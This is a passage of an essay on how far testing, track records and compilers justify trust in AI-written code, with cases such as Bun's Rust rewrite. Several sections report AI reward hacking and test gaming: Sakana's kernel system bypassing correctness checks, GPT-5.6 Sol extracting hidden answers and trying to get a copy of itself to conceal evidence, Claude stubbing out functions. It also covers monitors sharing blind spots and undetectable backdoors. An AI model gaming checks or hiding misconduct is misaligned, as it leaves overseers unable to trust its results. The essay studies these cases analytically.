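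*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that assessing a model's reliability takes statistical and technical expertise that the people it affects cannot be expected to have. Schmidt and Blatt would leave much of this assessment to certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards. They also think that reliability depends on the user. In one of their examples, a rescue robot maps radiation but is designed to detect it only from solid objects. A police officer who knows this will distrust the map in a contaminated laboratory, but one who doesn't may believe it and walk into danger. Certifiers therefore need to know the system's main parts, its design choices and the problems its developers expect. This requires some understanding of how the system works, but much less than they would need to predict the effect of changing any part of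 it.

### Which process produced this program?

Norman's diary covers his hunches about where the President is. If he began having hunches about the Pope, it would be less clear what to conclude. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised the general difficulty in "The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" (1998). Someone who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree is seeing, seeing in good light and recognising a tree by its leaves. Each of these processes has a different success rate, and reliabilists have to say which one determines whether the person's belief is justified. A description that is too broad mixes good cases with bad ones, while one so narrow that it fits only a single case allows a success rate of only 0% or 100%.

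Suppose the payroll firm wants a new program that can handle backdated pay rises. The AI model it plans to use has written 1,000 programs, of which 900 worked. Of the 50 that were payroll programs, 49 worked. Of the four payroll programs that had to handle backdated pay rises, two worked. The success rate is 90%, 98% or 50%, depending on how the firm describes the process. The last figure comes from the most similar programs, but four cases are very little evidence.

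The problem gets worse when AI companies replace their models every few months. A new model has no record if the process is defined as "this model writing payroll programs". The record is long if the process is "AI models writing programs", but most of it comes from models that may have had different strengths and faults. By the time the new model has a useful record on payroll programs, its maker may have replaced it too. Ferrario and colleagues treat the task, the AI system and the way people use it as fixed when they define a process, and warn that updates can "rapidly erode the historical basis for justification". *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes a related problem, "update opacity", in which users cannot tell how or why an update has changed a system.

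A finished artefact is easier to deal with. The old payroll program does not change when a company retires the model that wrote it, so its two years of correct payslips still count. But an artefact's circumstances can change. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, the rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the 16 bits allotted to it in the software. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket broke up and destroyed itself. Durán uses the case to show how a reliable system can fail badly, but it also illustrates the generality problem, because none of the software's excellent flight record came from an Ariane 5.

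Some defenders of reliabilism reply that anyone who learns from experience has this problem. An insurer, for example, has to decide whether to judge a driver by age, town or type of car. That is true, but the firm still doesn't know which figure to use. A sensible policy is to start with the most similar cases and include less similar ones only if there is reason to think the differences don't matter. The firm can sometimes test whether they do, for instance by giving a new model the 50 payroll tasks that the old one did. When it can't test a difference, it has to know something about what makes such programs fail. An engineer who knew how large a number the Ariane software could store, and how fast the new rocket would travel, could have said in advance that the old record did not apply.

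### Instruments trusted on theory and on success

Scientists trust an instrument partly because they know how its design produces correct readings, according to Eamon Duede's "Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence" (2022). They trust human experts for other reasons. Duede argues that deep learning models, which are large neural networks trained on examples, resemble both in some ways, but that neither kind of justification fits them. Their users therefore have to rely much more on the models' past success.

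The difference matters most outside the conditions that people have tested. Someone who knows that a thermometer works by the expansion of liquid mercury can tell without testing it that it will fail below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. A neural network that estimated the temperature from photographs of a street might be just as accurate on ordinary days, but nobody could work out its limits this way.

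One reply is that scientists have also trusted instruments simply because they worked. Galileo demonstrated his telescope in Venice in 1609, two years before Johannes Kepler published a good theory of how it worked. People could check the telescope by looking at a distant ship and waiting for it to come into port. But that check did not settle whether the telescope could be trusted when it showed moons around Jupiter, where nobody could go and look.

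Another way to justify trusting an instrument is to compare its results with those of an instrument that works differently. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that light microscopes and electron microscopes show the same tiny bodies in blood platelets, and that it would be a strange coincidence if both produced the same illusion. Scientists can make this argument without a complete theory of either microscope, but they must know that the two work differently. Agreement between two AI models trained on much the same data is weaker evidence, because they may well make the same mistakes.

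*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) applies computational reliabilism to a case where direct checks are impossible. It accepts that people can establish that a method is reliable without understanding its inner workings, but treats how to evaluate the method as a separate question. Astronomers can test an imaging method on simulated data for which they know the right answer. They then need reasons to think the simulation is enough like a real black hole, and those reasons come from physics, whether or not anyone understands the method.

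## How much testing can establish

Testing can sometimes prove that a program is correct. The best-known example is the sorting network, a fixed series of compare-and-swap elements. Each element compares the numbers at two places in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, and the choice of places never depends on the numbers. Testing a network on every order of 16 different numbers would take about 2.1 × 10^13 tests. But by the 0-1 principle, a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every sequence of numbers of the same length. Eight tests are therefore enough for three numbers, and 2^16, or 65,536, are enough for 16.

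The tests are a proof only if the tester knows that the program is such a network. Suppose a program counts the zeros in its input, writes that many zeros and fills the remaining places with ones. It passes all 65,536 tests, but given 16 airspeed readings it would return 16 ones. To rule this out, someone has to inspect the program, by hand or with another program, and confirm that it contains only compare-and-swap elements. That is much easier than understanding why this arrangement of elements sorts. So people can have excellent grounds for trusting a sorting network while understanding very little about how it works.

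AI-written programs rarely have such a convenient structure. A payroll program, for example, adds, multiplies, looks things up and treats some employees as special cases. Its testers check only a sample of payslips, and no theorem shows that if those are correct, the rest are too.

### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a program fails at random on a fraction p of its inputs. Its chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the program has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests but less than a 5% chance of passing 300. The chance of passing every test falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians therefore give 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. This means that a program with a higher failure rate would have failed at least one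 of the tests at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

For many purposes, testing can be enough. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a firm can be 95% confident that a program's failure rate is no more than one in 1,000, without knowing how the program works. But when failures could kill people, the rate must be far lower. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that the most frequently quoted requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures an hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement, testers would need to run it for about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

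Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

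The amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs rather than the number of hours. A flight control system may receive ten inputs a second, and nobody can reduce that rate. If a system needed only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure of a million years would shrink to 16 days. A payroll program is closer to this case. However, someone also has to check whether each output is right, and working out an employee's correct pay takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

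A program usually improves as testers find and fix its faults, but more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total running time in testing grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

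### The chance of surviving as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep running without failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about its failure rate, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing, and so an even chance of running for another t₀.

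The formula follows from a short calculation. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of surviving for t₀ is e^(−λt₀), and the chance of surviving for t₀ and then a further t is e^(−λ(t₀ + t)). If every value of λ is equally likely beforehand, integrating each expression over λ gives 1/t₀ and 1/(t₀ + t). Dividing the second by the first gives t₀/(t₀ + t).

By this calculation, the payroll program with two years of correct payslips has a 50% chance of lasting another two years, and a 95% chance of lasting about five more weeks. The firm may well be more confident than that, but the extra confidence has to come from other knowledge it probably has, such as how payroll programs usually fail. That knowledge must be strong. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure, and can test for only a thousand, must start the test already more or less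 believing that the program will run that long.

Such a belief could come from the maker's record. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and people start with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If an AI model's first ten programs were all extremely reliable, the chance that its next one will be too is 11 in 12. That chance is encouraging for payroll software but alarmingly low for aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good record and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

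Some complex products are extraordinarily reliable. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. People learned this by using many switches, so the record could not have helped anyone decide whether to use the first one. The same difficulty appears in the international safety standard IEC 61508, which, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

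### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All these figures depend on the assumptions that testers sample their tests from the conditions in which the artefact will be used, that failures are independent, and that the artefact behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Tests often differ from use in ways their designers have not noticed. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks for AI systems that write programs for graphics chips, checked those programs on random inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that these tests did not cover different memory layouts, data sizes or hardware. One program that KernelBench graded as correct lacked a safeguard it needed when parts of it ran in parallel. A million more random inputs of the same kind would not show whether a program works with a layout that none of them used. Random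 tests can also miss errors that only rare inputs trigger, such as the division error found in Intel's Pentium chip in 1994.

Mechanical engineers can use one test to infer how a structure will handle conditions they haven't tested, which programmers mostly cannot do. If a wing survives a load well beyond anything expected in flight, it will almost certainly survive a smaller one. But a program that handles 100 and 200 correctly may fail on 150, and testers usually have no single quantity they can increase to make everything harder for it at once. Littlewood and Strigini add that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

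Tests can also fail to be independent simply because they repeat almost the same case. If the payroll firm has 50 employees, two years give it 1,200 payslips, and the 3/n rule puts the error rate at no more than one in 400. But if most of the staff earn a fixed salary, the program does almost the same sum for them every month. The twenty-fourth correct payslip then adds little evidence to the first, so the firm has far fewer than 1,200 independent tests.

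The assumption of independence matters even more when engineers use several versions of a program to protect against faults in any one of them. Suppose three teams write the same control program, the versions vote on every output, and each version fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 10^12 runs. At one run a second, this gives a failure rate of about 10^-8 an hour, which is too low to establish by testing the whole system. But Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

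Experiments suggest that separately written programs do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, that is a sign that the next may fail on it too. The same applies to payroll programs written by three different AI systems, since a pay rule that is hard for one is probably hard for the others.

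Volkswagen's diesel cars are a famous example of a product that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to recognise an official emissions test. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test a million times and calculated a tight upper bound from the results, but it would have held only for cars in laboratories. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They did this without reading the software, by using a test that it could not distinguish from normal driving.

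### Programs that pass without doing the work

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive, but an AI system that searches for whatever gets the best score can produce similar software without being told to. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) described a system from the company Sakana AI that wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The system translated an existing operation into a kernel, then repeatedly altered the kernel to make it faster. Sakana claimed speedups of up to 381 times and released about 30,000 kernels as a "verified" dataset.

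Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes a similar weakness in KernelBench, which ran a correct program before the candidate, so the candidate could reuse that program's answer instead of computing its own. Such a candidate would be very fast and give the right answer on every input tested, but it would fail whenever there was no answer to reuse.

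Sakana's own researchers later examined the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an improved system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels that exploited loopholes had shown speedups of 50 to 120 times. In some tasks the right answer barely changed from one random input to another, so a kernel could skip much of the work and still pass. The researchers built stricter tests that vary the inputs and the starting conditions.

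So flaws in the measure accounted for about half of the speed in that average. Ordinary bugs don't tend to occur where the tests would miss them, so a random sample has a fair chance of finding them. But a system that tries thousands of candidates and keeps whatever scores best tends to accumulate faults that the tests miss. The 3/n rule is then of little use, because the selection favors faults that don't show up in the sample.

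More capable models have made the problem worse for people who measure them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

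METR could not settle on a single time horizon. Counting cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, gave about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data on several of the longest tasks.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
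|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

None of these treatments is obviously right, because when a model cheats to get an answer, we can't tell whether it could have found the answer legitimately. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on results OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks.

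### Models that AI systems help to train

AI models are artefacts too, and AI systems now help to make them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner detail the August 2026 experiment on deception mentioned earlier. They had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to fix ten failures in small, openly available models. The failures included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, obeying disguised harmful requests, revealing private information and hiding uncertainty. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one chip.

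For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks. The researchers scored each method by the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap it closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would therefore score zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. This made it harder to score well by exploiting a single benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark entirely secret from them.

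The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the score on the secret benchmark. The researchers then used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour, and models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models in almost every case. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

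A model could have become worse in ways that these measures missed. The researchers rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but they tested each ability with only 200 to 300 questions, so their check let through any loss smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods passed, although they all reduced the ability to follow instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so it would have missed damage to anything else. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive a long period of further training on other tasks, and their benchmarks covered only failures that people already know about.

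A monitor flagged only 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it had copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. The researchers reported none of the flagged methods. But the monitor, like the agents, was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share their blind spots, much as separately written programs fail on the same hard inputs. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

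In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% for alignment in Petri's audits, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 60 hours of work, but its significance depends on how well the audits predict behaviour in use. They may predict it poorly, because AI models can sometimes tell that someone is testing them and may behave better when they can. Theorists have also proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a model can contain hidden behaviours that no feasible amount of testing would find.

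After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such serious misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. These tests should detect the same problem if it recurs.

### How much better testing restores

People who rely on testing can reasonably reply that testers can keep their tests secret, someone other than the maker can run them, and users can keep monitoring after release. Each of these measures recovers some of the evidence.

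Secret tests stop a maker from fitting an artefact to the questions. If the tests also resemble use, and nobody has used their results to choose the artefact, the 3/n rule applies again in full, so 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate at no more than 1%. The protection weakens with repeated use. If an AI system produces 150 useless methods, and each has a 2% chance of passing the secret tests by luck, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will pass. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues used the secret benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen one with Petri, whose results had played no part in the choice.

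The tests also have to stay secret. In its intermediate submissions to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits that would reveal information about the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block their agents' access to the secret data. But keeping tests secret doesn't help them catch failures they were never designed to detect, including those that an incomplete specification doesn't mention.

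Outside testers have less reason to overlook a fault, and they may think of conditions that the maker did not. They found the problems with both Sakana's claims and Volkswagen's cars. Kernel researchers now expect such problems. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with Sakana's archive on 59 problems, but only after reviewing the fastest kernels and rejecting any that gamed the test. That review examined the code instead of running it, so outside scrutiny sometimes helps by adding a little understanding as well as more tests.

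Outside testers still depend on what the maker lets them see. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Monitoring a program in use completely solves the problem of making tests realistic, because every input is real. Hours of use can also add up quickly when a program has many users. An app that runs for an hour a day on a billion phones accumulates 3 × 10^9 hours in three days. A single copy running continuously would need 340,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years. These hours are only useful if people notice the failures, though, and the bug in TimSort was exposed only when researchers tried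 to prove the code correct. The count may also have to start again whenever the maker changes the program.

When monitoring finds no misconduct by an AI system, the system may be behaving well or it may be hiding what it does. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

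Monitoring also detects a failure only after it has happened. The firm can correct a wrong payslip the following month, so late detection is acceptable there. But if the payroll program e-mails everyone's bank details to a stranger on 29 February, a firm that watches its network traffic will discover the leak only after the stranger has the details.

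## Compilers and programs written by AI

People rely every day on program code that nobody has read. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Suppose a payroll program contains these two lines in the language C:

```
pay = hours * rate;
pay = pay + bonus;
```

A typical compiler turns the two lines into instructions that fetch the hours, multiply them by the rate, add the bonus and store the result in memory as the pay. It doesn't store the pay after the first line, because the second line would immediately overwrite it. So the output no longer matches the source line by line, and in a large program the compiler makes many changes like this. Almost nobody looks at the result. The exceptions include people who write compilers, people who need every bit of speed, and people who certify the most critical aircraft software, who must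 do extra checks on machine instructions they can't trace back to the source code.

Perhaps programmers can trust an AI model without reading its output, as they do with a compiler, but that depends on why they trust compilers.

### How programmers stopped reading the output

In the early 1950s most programmers wrote machine instructions themselves. John Backus, who led the development of IBM's FORTRAN language, recalled in "The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III" (1978) that they doubted any mechanical method could match their ingenuity. Earlier "automatic programming" systems had given them some reason for doubt by making programs run five or ten times slower. Backus's team feared that programmers would reject FORTRAN if its compiled programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. The doubts he describes were mostly about the speed of the translated programs, not their correctness.

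When the compiler began to produce fragments of programs, the team read them and was often astonished. Some instructions corresponded to no statement in the source. The same loop statement might produce no instructions in one program and many scattered ones in another. But whoever had written the relevant part of the compiler could explain each surprise. IBM released FORTRAN in 1957. A year later, more than half of 26 surveyed computer installations used it for most of their problems.

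Compilers therefore show that people can justifiably trust code that nobody has read. But Backus's colleagues understood the process that produced the code, so the example doesn't show that understanding is unnecessary. Someone who thinks trust requires understanding can instead make the narrower claim that somebody must understand either the artefact or the process that made it.

### Why programmers trust compilers, and how often they are wrong

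C has a published standard that defines what each valid program must do, so when a compiled program goes wrong, people can usually determine whether the error is in the source code or the compiler. A compiler also normally gives the same output for the same source and settings. Its developers run large test suites before each release, and a popular compiler has so many users that a bug that affects ordinary programs rarely stays hidden for long.

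A blog post from the software company Mechanical Orchard about trusting AI-written code plays down the importance of repeatable output. The author points out that the engines that run JavaScript in web browsers probably produce different machine code from one run to the next, and people trust them anyway. The author thinks people trust compilers mainly because compilers have done what people wanted for a long time. The JavaScript example is a good one, but it also suggests that a defined language matters more than identical output, since two different translations are equally good if both do what the definition requires.

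Compilers have a good but far from perfect record. "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011), by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program does arithmetic and then prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. Csmith avoids operations that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, because correct compilers may handle them differently. If the checksums still differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and the researchers can tell this without knowing the right answer or understanding the program.

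Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of LLVM replaced the test "x is 0 or x is less than −3" with "x is less than −3". This replacement is valid only if the first number, 0, is less than the second, −3. LLVM checked this, but it treated both numbers as unsigned, which turned −3 into a huge positive number. As a result, the new test wrongly failed when x was 0.

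Most programmers had never noticed these bugs, which is some evidence that they seldom affect ordinary code, although GCC's developers gave 25 of them top priority. The researchers also never saw a majority of compilers give the same wrong answer. By contrast, Knight and Leveson's 27 versions of one program often failed on the same inputs. Comparing separately written programs can therefore work well, but people have to find out case by case whether it does.

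### Proving that a translation is right

One compiler did much better than the others. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, which he described in "Formal verification of a realistic compiler" (2009), has a machine-checked proof that it translates correctly. If S is a source program and T is its translation, the theorem is roughly:

If Comp(S) = OK(T) and S is safe, then for every behaviour B, T ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

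Comp(S) = OK(T) means the compiler accepted S and produced T. T ⇓ B means T can run with observable behaviour B, which covers what the program reads and writes and whether it stops. A source program is safe if it never does anything undefined. The theorem therefore means that the translation of a safe program never does anything the source program could not have done. Leroy noted that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so people still have to test whether CompCert accepts the programs they need.

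By early 2011 the Csmith team had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong translations. The few errors they had found earlier lay outside what the proof covered.

CompCert's theorem lets people apply what they know about the source to the compiled program. If an auditor has shown that the payroll source never pays anyone twice, the compiled program doesn't either. But if the source has the wrong overtime rule, the compiled program will have it too.

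Proving a whole compiler correct is laborious, and the proof may need repair whenever the compiler changes. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed an alternative called translation validation, which checks each output instead of the compiler. Suppose the source sets x to a + b and then sets y to a + b, and the compiler saves time by adding once and copying the result. A validator works through both versions with symbols in place of numbers, finds that each leaves x and y equal to a + b, and accepts the translation. If it can't show that the two versions agree, it rejects the translation, which may still be correct. The compiler can then use a simpler translation instead.

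CompCert itself uses this method to decide which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers. A program that has not been proved correct makes the choices, and a checker that has been proved correct accepts or rejects them. People therefore need not understand how the program made its choices, which counts against even the narrower claim that somebody must understand either the artefact or its maker. They still need a source program whose meaning they know and a checker they have reason to trust. As Ken Thompson argued in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, reading a program's source code is not enough to establish what the program does when it runs.

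### Is an AI model a new kind of compiler?

Like a compiler, an AI model turns something a person wrote into code that the person may never read, but it usually starts from a request in ordinary language rather than a program. Suppose the payroll firm asks a model to pay staff time and a half for overtime, and an employee on £20 an hour works four ten-hour days in a week. She earns £880 if overtime means anything beyond eight hours in a day, but £800 if it means anything beyond 40 hours in a week. The request doesn't specify which is right, and a translation validator couldn't determine it either, because the request has no defined meaning to compare the program with.

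Compilers and models also make different mistakes. When LLVM dropped the case where x was 0, nobody could have thought the programmer meant that. A model that chooses the wrong overtime rule may write clean code that produces believable payslips. If it also writes the tests, they may well contain the same misreading. Such a mistake can go unnoticed through long use, because the people who see the payslips may not know the rule.

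Variation between runs matters much more for programs written by AI than for compilers. Programmers normally keep the source code and recompile it when needed. If the firm kept only its request and had a model write the program again each month, the overtime rule might change from one month to the next. Mechanical Orchard mentions whenwords, a software library that contains specifications and tests but no code. Users who each have a model write the code may end up with different programs, so one user's good experience is weaker evidence that another user's program will work. Most firms keep the generated program, which solves this problem but makes the program their source code.

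Models also change often, as compilers do, but a new version of GCC has to follow the same language definition as the old one, and developers can run the same tests on both. Mechanical Orchard describes an AI model as a service that keeps changing without a published list of changes. Backus's colleagues could explain why their compiler had rearranged an expression, but nobody can yet explain in comparable detail why a model used one overtime rule instead of the other.

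The analogy works best when the input is already a program, because then people know what the output should do.

### A million lines in 11 days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside web browsers, gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers free memory themselves. Forgetting to free memory, or freeing it twice, kept causing bugs in Bun. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most programs that use memory they have already freed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so Claude was Sumner's employer's product.

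Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel, and two other copies reviewed each change. In an example Sumner gives, the reviewer saw only the change, not the reasons for it, and was told to assume it was wrong. Reviewers caught mistakes that the Rust compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. In one false start, Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, and Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, a simple case of test gaming. He had to change the instructions.

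The translation could be checked against the old Zig code and Bun's test suite. The tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the translation after every test had passed on every system and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints from critics that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. This would not contradict Sumner's account, which covers only skipped and deleted tests.

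Sumner read the guide, checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared much of the Rust code with the original Zig. But the change added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them all in 11 eight-hour days would have required a pace of more than three lines a second. He relied mainly on tests and on evidence about the process.

By July, people had found 19 faults that the translation introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Many came from code that looked the same in both languages but meant something different. One line of the Zig code checked an assumption and also recorded a file that Bun needed for updating web pages during development. In Zig, that line runs in every version of the program. The Rust line that replaced it runs only in the debugging version, so the released version no longer recorded the file. Someone who didn't know this rule of Rust could easily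 have compared the two lines and approved the translation.

Reading the code would more easily have caught another fault. Claude had set a value to 64 that should have been 2,048, and had marked it as a placeholder in a comment. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. No test had failed because of it, but a reader who searched for unfinished work would have found the comment without understanding much of the program.

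The day after the merge, someone outside the project reported that the new code failed even basic checks by Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour in Rust programs (wiggels-dev, 2026). Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* explains that ordinary Rust code could get a reference to memory it had already freed. Rust normally prevents this, but programmers can mark code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves. In July about 4% of Bun's Rust was in unsafe blocks, many of them needed for calling libraries in other languages. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) counts 36 security problems that the team fixed in the week of the merge. Some of these may have been faults in the old code that Claude had translated faithfully.

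Comparing new code with old code can't reveal faults in the old code. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen quotes Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, who complained of "hacks on top of hacks" and misused assertions in Bun's original code. Sumner describes an error at the edge of a list. The Zig version already had this error, but the smaller file-name limit made it easier to trigger. Piirainen also argues that so much unsafe code undermines the reason for moving to Rust.

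The new version still worked well in use. Sumner says it fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. In one test, after building the same project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. The database company Prisma found that the Rust version behaved better than the old release under the conditions Prisma cared about, but said people still had to audit the unsafe code and review the translation. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the new Bun in June, and Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked his copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number that didn't yet exist as a stable release.

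The first stable release came in August. By then, Bun passed 1,517 more tests from the suite for Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript that Bun imitates (Bun, 2026). Other people wrote those tests for another program, so the tests are less likely to share the assumptions of Bun's own, although Bun's developers had been working to pass them. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that the October release fixed another 166 issues, so the 19 faults known in July may not be the final count.

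Bun's users had good reason to expect the translation to run most existing JavaScript correctly. They had much less reason to think it had no serious security flaws, and more tests of the same kind would not have helped much. The team used other methods, including 11 rounds of AI security review and about 100 billion automatically generated inputs to the parts of Bun that read files. Those inputs led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

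### A compiler that AI agents wrote

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a project that was harder because there was no existing program to translate. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust over two weeks, without internet access. The compiler is about 100,000 lines long and cost just under $20,000 to produce. It can compile Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

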